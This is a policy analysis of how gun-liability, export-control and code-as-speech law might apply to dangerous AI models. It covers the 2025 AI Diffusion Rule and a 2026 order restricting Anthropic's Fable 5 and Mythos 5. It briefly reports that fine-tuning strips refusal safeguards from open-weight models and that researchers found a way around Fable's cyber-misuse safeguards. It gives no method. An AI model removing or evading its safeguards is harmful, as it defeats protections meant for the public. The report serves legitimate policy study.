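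The 1968 Act covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule applying those words to gun kits. To decide whether a kit is readily convertible, the agency considers how easy the work is, how much time, skill and equipment it takes, and whether the buyer can obtain any missing parts. Manufacturers challenged the rule, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

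Under Justice Gorsuch's opinion, the object must be a weapon, and it must be able to fire, designed to fire or readily convertible to fire. He used the starter gun, which fires blanks at races and which the Act expressly includes, as a benchmark. An untrained person can convert one to fire bullets in less than an hour with common tools. One company's "Buy Build Shoot" kit easily met that benchmark, because someone who had never seen the kit before built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes with help from YouTube.

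The Court did not say exactly when a kit stops counting as a firearm. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand, where at some point the heap is gone but nobody can say which grain made the difference. A kit that lacks essential parts, or needs rare equipment and days of expert work, might not count. Critics think the Court should have left the matter to Congress. The Federalist Society's *In Bondi v. VanDerStok, the Supreme Court Missed an Opportunity* points out that legislators had repeatedly declined to extend the Act to kits.

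California has applied a similar idea to complete guns. Some popular pistols will fire automatically once the owner fits a small device to the back of the slide. Federal law already bans the device, but people can make or buy one cheaply. Under a 2025 California law, dealers may not sell new pistols whose design makes this conversion easy, so manufacturers have to consider how customers will modify their pistols after the sale.

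### Could "readily converted" apply to an open-weight model?

An open-weight model that refuses dangerous requests is somewhat like one of these pistols. It is safe as supplied, but a user can remove the safeguard, and Bengio and colleagues report that a little further training is enough to do so. A legislature could ask whether someone with ordinary programming skills could make the model give a defined level of help with biological weapons, using less than a week of work and $1,000 of computing power. A model whose only safeguard was its training to refuse would probably fail this test. A model that had never learned the dangerous material would be more likely to pass, much like a kit with essential parts missing, unless a user could easily train it on that material.

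Gorsuch's requirement that the object be a weapon would not carry over to AI. The firearms agency has no authority over industrial tools, even those that drive nails with an explosive charge, because they are not instruments of combat. A general-purpose model is much more like the nail gun than the pistol kit. An AI statute would have to replace "weapon" with a measure of dangerous capability, and researchers still disagree about how much current models help with harmful uses.

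It makes sense to judge a pistol kit by how hard it is for an ordinary buyer to assemble, because every buyer has to do that work. But one expert can remove a model's safeguards and post the altered version for everyone else, so attackers who download it need no conversion skills. A sensible test for models would therefore be based on what a skilled and determined person could do, and a model would have to resist much more than $1,000 of effort to pass.

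The cost of conversion may also fall after release. Suppose removing a model's safeguards costs $100,000 at release, and better methods cut that cost by 90% each year. Two years later it costs $1,000, and nobody can recall the copies. A gun company that misjudges the line can at least change the next batch. An AI developer would need a wide margin of safety before release, which would keep some harmless models off the market.

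### Proposals to shield AI developers

Two recent American bills would limit AI developers' liability in return for publishing safety information.

| | Gun makers' shield | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm covered** | Criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun | AI errors when licensed professionals serve clients | Very large harms from weapons or from AI acting without meaningful human intervention |
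| **What the company must do** | Hold a federal licence, if it makes or deals in guns | Publish how the model works and its limits | Publish a safety protocol and a report on test results |
| **Are reckless companies protected?** | Usually | No | No |
| **Status** | Law since 2005 | No recorded progress since June 2025 | Back in a Senate committee since May 2026 |

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act). It deals with everyday mistakes, such as a doctor relying on an AI system that misreads a scan. The developer would be immune from suits over the error if it had published a description of the model's training, testing and limits, along with the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. It would also have to warn professionals about known weaknesses, and update these documents within 30 days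 of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault.

The Office of Senator Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) argues that the bill does not grant blanket immunity and that professionals should stand behind the advice they give. The exchange is fairly sensible for errors in ordinary professional work, because a trained person is there to catch them. It would not protect the developer in the worked case, since an attacker is not a professional serving a client. The bill attracted no cosponsors, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

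The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, addresses the kind of harm in the worked case. As Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, the bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing or exceed a set amount of computation in training. It applies when a model causes or "materially enables" at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

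A developer would be liable for such a disaster only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. In return, it would have to publish a protocol for assessing and reducing the risks, and a summary of its test results. It could instead rely on a protocol it had already produced, if it also accepted the European Union's requirements or let a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI (2025) had asked California for a similar concession the previous August.

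The bill's details favour developers considerably. The shield depends on following the protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so on a natural reading a developer could describe a monitoring system, abandon it the day after launch and keep the shield unless a court found the developer reckless. A developer could also skip the paperwork if it reasonably foresaw no material difference from a model it had already evaluated. The shield applies only when there are at least 100 victims, so a merely careless developer could be liable for 99 deaths but not for 100.

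OpenAI supported the bill at first, arguing that it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who also disliked it. Anat Lior noted that the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, and Gabriel Weil thought a published plan was far too little to ask in exchange for near-total protection. *It's just a bill* (Capitol Fax, 2026) mentions a Secure AI Project poll, which found that 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question as reported did not mention the bill's safety conditions, so the poll is weak evidence of what people would think of liability protection with stricter conditions.

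OpenAI withdrew its support for the bill on 12 May and endorsed compulsory outside audits, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). Ten days later the bill went back to the committee that assigns bills (BillTrack50). In July, Illinois enacted a different law that requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

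The policy analyst Dean Ball once suggested that a federal shield was the easiest goal for AI companies to unite behind, according to the California State Senate's *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*. Recent proposals mostly go the other way. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier to sue AI developers. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing AI bills on subjects that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

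### The worked case under a gun-style bargain

If Congress gave AI developers the gun makers' shield word for word, the families of a million victims of an attack could not argue in court that a safer design would have prevented it, because the attacker's crime would count as the sole cause. This would rule out the test based on reasonable alternative designs, the most promising of those that copyright lawyers have proposed.

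Negligent entrustment might still work against a hosted developer, which deals directly with its users and so resembles a dealer as well as a manufacturer. An automatic flag with a less than 1% chance of being right would not show that a user was "likely" to do harm. But if reviewers narrowed the list to 180 accounts, half of them belonging to attackers, the families would have a serious argument. They would not need to prove that the developer wanted the attack, so on this point the developer would be more exposed than under accomplice law, even with the gun makers' shield. The test also covers what a developer "should know", so avoiding looking would protect it less. A developer that posted its weights for anyone to download would be practically immune, because it never dealt with the attacker.

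Under SB 3444, both versions of the model would get the same protection if the developer had completed the paperwork. The families would have to prove recklessness, which again depends on whether an extra 0.2% chance of catastrophe is a "substantial" risk. The open-weight developer would have slightly less paperwork, since the bill requires a monitoring plan only for models the developer itself deploys.

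Controlling access in advance, the other half of the bargain, would do more to prevent the attack, but a gun-style background check is poorly suited to AI. Suppose 20 of the 100 would-be attackers have a disqualifying criminal record and none of them gets around the check. The added expected deaths would fall from 2,000 to 1,600 a year, but a billion users would each wait ten minutes, a total of 19,000 years.

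Machine gun law is a better model because it reserves the strictest control for the most dangerous product. If only the 1 million users who wanted advanced help with pathogens had to prove who they were and where they worked, their combined wait would be 19 years. Nearly everyone else would be unaffected. The check would have to cover each person's job and purpose, since a criminal record is a very weak predictor of who might build a biological weapon.

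The developer of an open-weight model could check only the people who download it from the official source. The same weakness exists with guns, but on a smaller scale, because a straw buyer has to purchase every gun he passes on, whereas someone who passes the check for an open-weight model can give a copy to everyone who failed it. Records of the original downloads would also be nearly useless to the police. If the developer hosted the model instead, its logs could help them identify the attacker and perhaps stop a second attack.

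### How far does the comparison with guns go?

The US Second Amendment protects a right to keep and bear arms, and Congress listed that right first among its reasons for the 2005 shield. It feared that lawsuits would restrict guns in ways legislators could not, by making them too expensive or driving their makers out of business. The amendment also limits advance control, because courts strike down gun restrictions that lack a historical precedent. No amendment protects a right to own an AI model as such, although freedom of speech may cover publishing its code. Legislators therefore have more room to control AI in advance than they have with guns, and less constitutional reason to shield its makers.

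Guns are also made to injure, and their lawful value for hunting and self-defence depends on the same power to kill that makes them useful to murderers. A manufacturer therefore cannot remove the danger and keep the product. An AI developer often can, by filtering a few dangerous questions. This makes a shield against claims about unsafe design harder to justify for AI developers, though they might argue that they deserve at least as much protection as gun makers because their product is far less dangerous in ordinary use.

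Finally, most gun deaths occur one at a time. Nearly 47,000 people in the United States died from gun injuries in 2023, more than half of them by suicide. Background checks can let some dangerous buyers through and still be worthwhile, because each failure usually leads to few deaths, whereas a single failure in the worked case leads to a million.

The number of deaths also affects whether victims can be compensated. The Sandy Hook settlement paid nine families about $8 million each. At that rate, 100 deaths would cost $800 million, which a large AI company could pay, and a million deaths would cost $8 trillion, which no company or insurer could. A shield like SB 3444 would therefore deprive victims of the most compensation in disasters with hundreds or thousands of deaths, where a successful lawsuit could have compensated them.

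## Can a government license the export of code?

A government can require a licence before anyone sends code abroad, and the United States did so for encryption software for decades. But under current American rules, most software needs no licence once anyone can download it. A developer that sent a model's weights privately to one foreign customer could therefore face more legal duties than one that posted them publicly online.

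The question arose mostly from a long dispute over encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials wanted to keep strong encryption away from foreign armies and criminals, but banks, online shops and mathematicians wanted to use and publish it. The government eventually dropped most of its export controls.

### How export licensing works

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technical knowledge with civilian uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system, while the State Department has a separate and stricter one for weapons. An exporter goes through these steps:

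1. **Is the item covered?** Most published information and software falls outside the regulations altogether.
2. **What is it?** The exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a number and the reasons for control. Encryption software is 5D002. Items that are covered but not listed are called EAR99.
3. **Where is it going?** The exporter checks those reasons against a chart of countries, so the same software may need a licence for one country and not for another.
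4. **Who will receive it, and what will they do with it?** Some buyers are off limits, and so are some uses, including biological weapons.
5. **Does an exception apply?** An exception lets the exporter go ahead without a licence if it meets certain conditions.

Most commercial exports need no licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Classification*. The list controls specific items, but a separate catch-all rule covers any item intended for certain uses. Under that rule, a seller needs a licence to export even an ordinary laptop if they know the buyer wants it for a biological weapons programme.

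Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. A conversation or a look at the equipment can be enough. A company in Boston might need a licence to explain a manufacturing process to its own engineer from China, unless she is a permanent resident of the United States.

The definition of an export is even wider for encryption software. Under a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, posting such software on a website that foreigners can reach counts as an export unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against transfers abroad or the software qualifies for an exemption.

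### Encryption as a munition

For most of its history, encryption was used mainly by governments and armies. Academic research and computer networks changed that from the 1970s, but the State Department kept treating encryption software as a munition. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals court opinion from the Ninth Circuit about a mathematician's program, quotes an official's explanation that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign targets, terrorists and drug smugglers to hide their communications from American intelligence.

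The main compromise was a limit on the length of keys. A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. In the early 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only with keys of 40 bits or fewer, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. A machine testing a billion keys a second would try them all in 18 minutes. The same machine would need more than two years for a 56-bit key, and about 10,000 billion billion years for the 128-bit keys that American customers could use at home. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used borrowed computers to break a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser in about eight days.

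In December 1996 President Clinton moved export licensing of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. But encryption still faced stricter rules than other software. Exporters could not use the usual exemptions for software that was already public, came from basic research or was available from foreign suppliers. Encryption code also needed a licence if it was exported on a floppy disk, but not in a printed book.

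The US government lifted most of its export controls on encryption between 1998 and 2000. It first dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger products to users such as banks and insurers. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, and let programmers post source code online if they notified the government.

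### The rules that remain

Encryption is still on the control list, but two tests now free most of what ordinary people use.

The first is for mass-market products. Broadly, a product qualifies if the public can buy it through normal retail channels, users cannot easily change its encryption, and they can install it without much help from the supplier. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011), a mass-market program can fall outside the regulations entirely if the company also makes it publicly available. The Bureau's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives free apps as a common example.

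The other test applies to published source code, the text of a program as programmers write it. A Bureau of Industry and Security rule exempts publicly available encryption source code from the regulations once its publisher has met any duty to notify the government. Since 2021, that duty has applied only to non-standard cryptography. The compiled program is also exempt if its source code qualifies.

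Other published software needs no notice. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, explains that the regulations explicitly exempt most open-source software and technology. But the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) still controls some software for producing firearms after publication, mainly files posted online that are ready to feed into a 3D printer or similar machine. A new exception for the weights of dangerous AI models could use the same kind of rule.

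### What the controls achieved and what they cost

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how many useful messages the government read because of the controls. The controls probably delayed encryption by default in ordinary products, and that delay would have helped an agency collecting communications in bulk. They were much less likely to stop a determined buyer. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Such surveys did not show how many people had switched to foreign suppliers, but they made it hard to argue that criminals could not send secure messages without an American export licence.

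Some of the cost appeared only 15 years later. To serve customers abroad, web servers had supported weak "export-grade" encryption as well as the strong kind, and many of them still did in 2015. Two teams of researchers showed how an attacker who could intercept a connection might exploit this:

- **FREAK** tricked a browser and a server into using a 512-bit key of a type that needs to be much longer to be safe. Breaking one took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. When the researchers announced the flaw, about 37% of secure websites with certificates that browsers trusted were open to it.
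- **Logjam** attacked a different way of agreeing on keys, and about 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. After a week of preparatory calculation for a commonly used set of numbers, the researchers could break each further connection in about a minute.

These figures measure exposure, not theft, and it is unknown how often anyone used either attack. Programming mistakes and outdated settings also contributed. Still, a rule meant to weaken foreigners' encryption left Americans less secure long after the government abandoned it.

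### Bernstein and Junger

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He was partly making a political point. Export regulations controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint, and Snuffle showed how to build encryption from a hash function. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code, a paper about it or a set of instructions in English. After he sued, the department accepted that the paper did not need a licence.

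In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that the licensing system was a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and that it violated the First Amendment. The court reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which hardly limited them. There was no deadline for a decision once an application reached the President, and no court could review a refusal.

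The judges called their ruling narrow. They did not hold that all software is expressive, and they gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Their reasoning seems to allow a licensing system with clear criteria, short deadlines and court review.

Judge Nelson, dissenting, saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine. He thought a few academics might discuss it, but nearly everyone else wanted it to keep messages secret. The majority replied that if "one drop" of function removed constitutional protection, the government could license a great deal of speech once computers could respond to spoken commands. The majority's example was hypothetical in 1999, but people now direct chatbots in plain English.

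On 30 September 1999, less than five months after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then loosened its export rules, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had more lasting success. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, and officials told him that four of his five programs were controlled. They also let him export a printed chapter of his textbook, but not an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

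That did not mean that Junger could post his programs. The Sixth Circuit said that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way", and national security might outweigh the interest in free exchange. The judges sent the case back for a lower court to consider the new, looser regulations. So neither case settled whether the government may require a licence to publish source code under a well-designed licensing system.

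A year later a third appeals court upheld a statute that banned a program for breaking the locks on DVDs. The judges accepted that code can be speech between programmers, but found that the ban applied to the program's ability to unlock a disc, not to any ideas it conveyed.

### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2013, the State Department used its weapons-export rules to make the company take the files down. It agreed in a 2018 settlement to let the company publish them, but by then they were widely available. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the company's latest case, reports millions of downloads.

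That case concerns a 2018 New Jersey law on digital instructions that "may be used" to print a gun. The law makes it a crime to give them to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company now screens its customers and excludes New Jersey residents without a federal firearms licence and anyone outside the United States.

In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to assume that it does. Whoever claims protection has to show that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates something. Judges should consider:

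- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what purpose it serves
- what, if anything, it communicates

The Third Circuit rejected the comparison with a musical score, because playing music is always expressive and running a program may not be. It preferred the law professor Orin Kerr's comparison with robbing a bank, which is an excellent way to teach bank robbery but is not protected speech. The company lost because it never explained in its complaint what each file did, and it had declined a chance to add the details. The court therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech.

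Lawyers read the decision differently. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says it improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code. Blackman and Flores, who represent the plaintiffs, call it a break with 25 years of agreement among appeals courts, and report that a judge in Florida adopted its test within two weeks. They have the better argument about what changed. In the Sixth Circuit, the government has to justify the restriction, and the court considers the program's function when deciding whether it has done so. In the Third Circuit, a court can end the case because of the program's function before the government has to justify anything.

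The Supreme Court may resolve the conflict. According to its docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey first chose not to respond, then filed a response on 25 November after the Court asked for one. At the start of December, the Court had not yet decided whether to take the case.

### Why control failed, and whether it would fail again

Encryption controls gave way for four main reasons, and only some of them apply to the weights of AI models.

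Buyers who were refused a strong American product could often find a foreign one. Buyers today can also find a foreign substitute for any model that Chinese developers have matched and released, so requiring a licence to export such a model would mostly hurt the American exporter. A licence could still delay the harm from a model without a foreign equal. If hosting the model in the worked case removed all of the added danger, and a foreign developer would publish an equivalent six months later, keeping the weights in the country for those six months would prevent about 1,000 expected deaths. Whether the licence is worthwhile depends on how long the lead lasts.

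A shop in Ohio and its customer in Germany have to use the same encryption, so weak export versions interfered with ordinary trade. AI developers can sell answers to foreign customers without sending them the weights, so there should be less commercial pressure to relax a control on weights. However, some developers' whole business is open models, and some foreign customers must keep sensitive data on their own machines.

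**Defensive value.** Encryption is a defence, and one person's strong encryption rarely makes anyone else's weaker. The Ninth Circuit noted in Bernstein that encryption might restore some of the privacy people had lost to electronic communication. A model's help with biology can serve both defenders and attackers. It might speed up vaccine design, but testing and manufacturing would still take months, and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

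Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, exported the book legally and scanned it back into a computer in Europe. This would be impractical for a large model, because a trillion parameters printed at 5,000 a page would fill 200 million pages. But if the model is published online, no one needs a printed copy, and the model is no easier to recall than a published program.

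A government has a better chance of controlling unpublished model weights than it had of controlling encryption. A good programmer could write a strong encryption program from a textbook, so keeping the American version secret achieved little. Rebuilding a frontier model from a paper describing it, by contrast, takes a huge amount of computing power.

A government might also consider allowing only a weakened version of a model abroad. Export-grade encryption is a discouraging precedent, but the comparison is imperfect because weak encryption failed at the job its users relied on it to do. A model that had never learned how to make pathogens more dangerous would be less useful to some foreign vaccine researchers, but it would work normally for a bank or a school.

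### Are weights speech?

The judges in these cases considered programs and design files that people had made deliberately. Model weights are different because a training process sets billions of numbers, and even the developer cannot interpret most of them.

One argument for treating weights as speech is that researchers publish them so that others can examine, test and modify them, which resembles the scientific exchange in Bernstein and Junger. Another is that a developer chooses what its model should say and what values it should show. Requiring a licence to publish a model could let officials favour models whose political answers they liked, which is the kind of abuse that the rule against prior restraints is meant to prevent.

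The argument against treating model weights as speech is that researchers explain ideas about AI by writing papers or sharing source code, while most people download weights to run them. On that view, weights are closest to object code, on which the Ninth Circuit gave no opinion. Under the Third Circuit's test, a laboratory sharing a small model for other scientists to study would have a good claim to protection, and a company releasing a finished product would have a weaker one, even if the two files had the same format.

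If a court decided that weights are speech, the government could still restrict them, but under the standard in Junger it would need evidence showing that the harm is real. A developer would bring up the inconclusive laboratory trial of novices, and the government could reply that the trial tested outdated models.

A licence would be harder to defend than a penalty for releasing a model that meets a clearly defined test of danger, because a licence requires people to ask for permission before release. The government can sometimes stop a publication for national security, but under the opinion in Bernstein it must prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. In the worked case, a million deaths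 would be irreparable, but an added chance of 0.2% a year is far too low to show that they would "surely" result.

### The worked case under the export rules

Suppose that the developer in the worked case is American. Its duties depend mainly on what it does with the weights.

| What the developer does | Does it need an export licence? |
|---|---|
| Keeps the weights on American servers and answers users abroad | Usually not for the model, though an answer containing controlled technology might need one |
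| Sends the weights privately to a foreign company | Perhaps, depending on the item, country, buyer and use |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | Generally not, because published software is exempt |
| Knowingly helps a user abroad build a biological weapon | Yes, and it would not get one |

The Commerce Department has traditionally held that letting people use software over the internet is not an export of it if they never get a copy. But if a model's answer included unpublished details of how to produce a listed pathogen, those details could be controlled technology, and giving them to a foreign student in Chicago could be a deemed export. An answer that only collects and explains published papers would probably be exempt. Much of the help that models give novices may be of this kind, so the rules could miss most of the uplift.

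The end-use rule has the same weakness as accomplice law, because it depends on what the developer knows about a particular user.

Nationality is also a poor predictor of who is dangerous. Suppose 60 of the 100 would-be attackers are abroad and the other 40 are American citizens in the United States. An export rule that worked perfectly would prevent at most 1,200 of the 2,000 added deaths a year. The same rule might make a lawful virologist in Kenya wait months for access that an American attacker already had.

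The Commerce Department could close the largest gap by keeping export controls on some published weights, as it did with encryption and files for printing guns. A developer would then need a licence before release, the only time a rule on weights can do much good. The rule would need a measurable threshold for dangerous capability, a short deadline and a right of appeal to a judge to have a reasonable chance in court. Even then, the 40 attackers at home could download a foreign model, because export law doesn't restrict what enters the country.

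## What happened when export controls were applied to AI models?

The United States has tried twice to control frontier models through export law, and neither attempt lasted. A January 2025 rule required licences for sending some model weights abroad, but the government dropped it before anyone had to comply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models, then withdrew the order 18 days later. The order went further than the encryption rules because it treated a foreigner's use of a model on Anthropic's own servers as an export.

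### A licence for closed weights

The first attempt was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to perform that many. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and officials would have considered the destination, the model's performance and the recipient's security. One of the Bureau's reasons was that a model trained on biological data might give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting advice to make weapons cheaply.

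The rule would have done little about the danger in the worked case. It left out open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released. It covered only copies of the weights, so a developer could still have let foreign users question the model without a licence. Training computation is a crude measure of biological danger, since a small model specialising in viruses could fall below the threshold and a huge model that had never learned any virology would exceed it. The rule was better suited to its main aim of keeping hostile states from stealing or diverting the most advanced weights.

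Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled innovation. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it 18 months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced the rule.

### Eighteen days in June

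On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The dispute was about hacking, but the legal method would work the same way for biology.

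Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever located. That included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Bureau uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

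Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a narrow flaw. The statement added that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in law.

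The restrictions were lifted in two stages. On 26 June a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations and allowed their foreign employees and Anthropic's to use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter left Fable 5 restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the approved list at any time. On 30 June a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

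In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. The third letter allows Commerce to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. According to Spencer Fane, the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no hearing or appeal. The firm represented a customer that sued over the order, so it had a motive to stress these gaps.

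It is hard to tell how serious the original danger was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws that Fable had found in the Amazon report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. But Anthropic ran the tests that support its own defence, and the government has not published its evidence. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cites a single-source report that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos and copying its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern. If it was the real one, the comparison with weaker models is largely irrelevant.

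The episode led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm to its business "existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that the company dropped the case once access returned. The court therefore never decided whether the order was lawful, and Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer.

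### Is using a hosted model an export?

The letter relied on two powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used this power. The second is a regulation that lets the Bureau require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

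Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis. But the risk of Russian intelligence using a model does not explain why a Canadian programmer needs a licence. The first ground has a procedural difficulty, because the Act requires consultation and public notice before the Commerce Department identifies an emerging technology. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether his department had followed those steps and whether other public models had the same hacking abilities.

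Even if both powers applied, the government would have to show that using a model over the internet is an export. The Bureau had taken the opposite view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the opinions held that a company exports nothing by letting foreigners use software on an American server, provided they cannot download the software and receive no code or controlled technology. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau still had the opinions on its website in June.

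The rule on deemed exports, which covers foreigners inside the United States, also seems to favour Anthropic. It applies to the "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Bureau said in 2016 potential access to technology is not enough to release it. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code.

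The government's best reply is probably distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled programs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. That comparison may be too favorable to Anthropic, because a rival that distils a model can gain much of its ability without reconstructing anything. But because distillation takes so many questions, it would justify limits on suspicious accounts much more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

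It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology", which export law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Unlike a recipe for growing a listed pathogen, a general-purpose model fits that definition badly, and Lutnick did not say in his letter which items Fable or Mythos was needed for. Mayer Brown observes that Commerce had previously treated weights or source code as the controlled item, never the model itself. The regulation's definition of technology does mention "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before AI models like these existed.

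The order's legality is disputed. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. A bill in Congress would settle part of the dispute.

The Remote Access Security Act would extend the 2018 statute to foreigners who access a controlled item through a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by the end of June, and it will lapse in January 2027 if the Senate does not pass it. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power now. The bill would not decide whether a model is a controlled item, so Anthropic could still argue that its model is not one even if the bill passed.

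The Bureau was more cautious with chips in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in countries of concern. The licence applies to the chips, which are clearly exports. Wiley's lawyers think this narrows the old position on remote access without overturning it.

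### Any dangerous capability, or only an added one?

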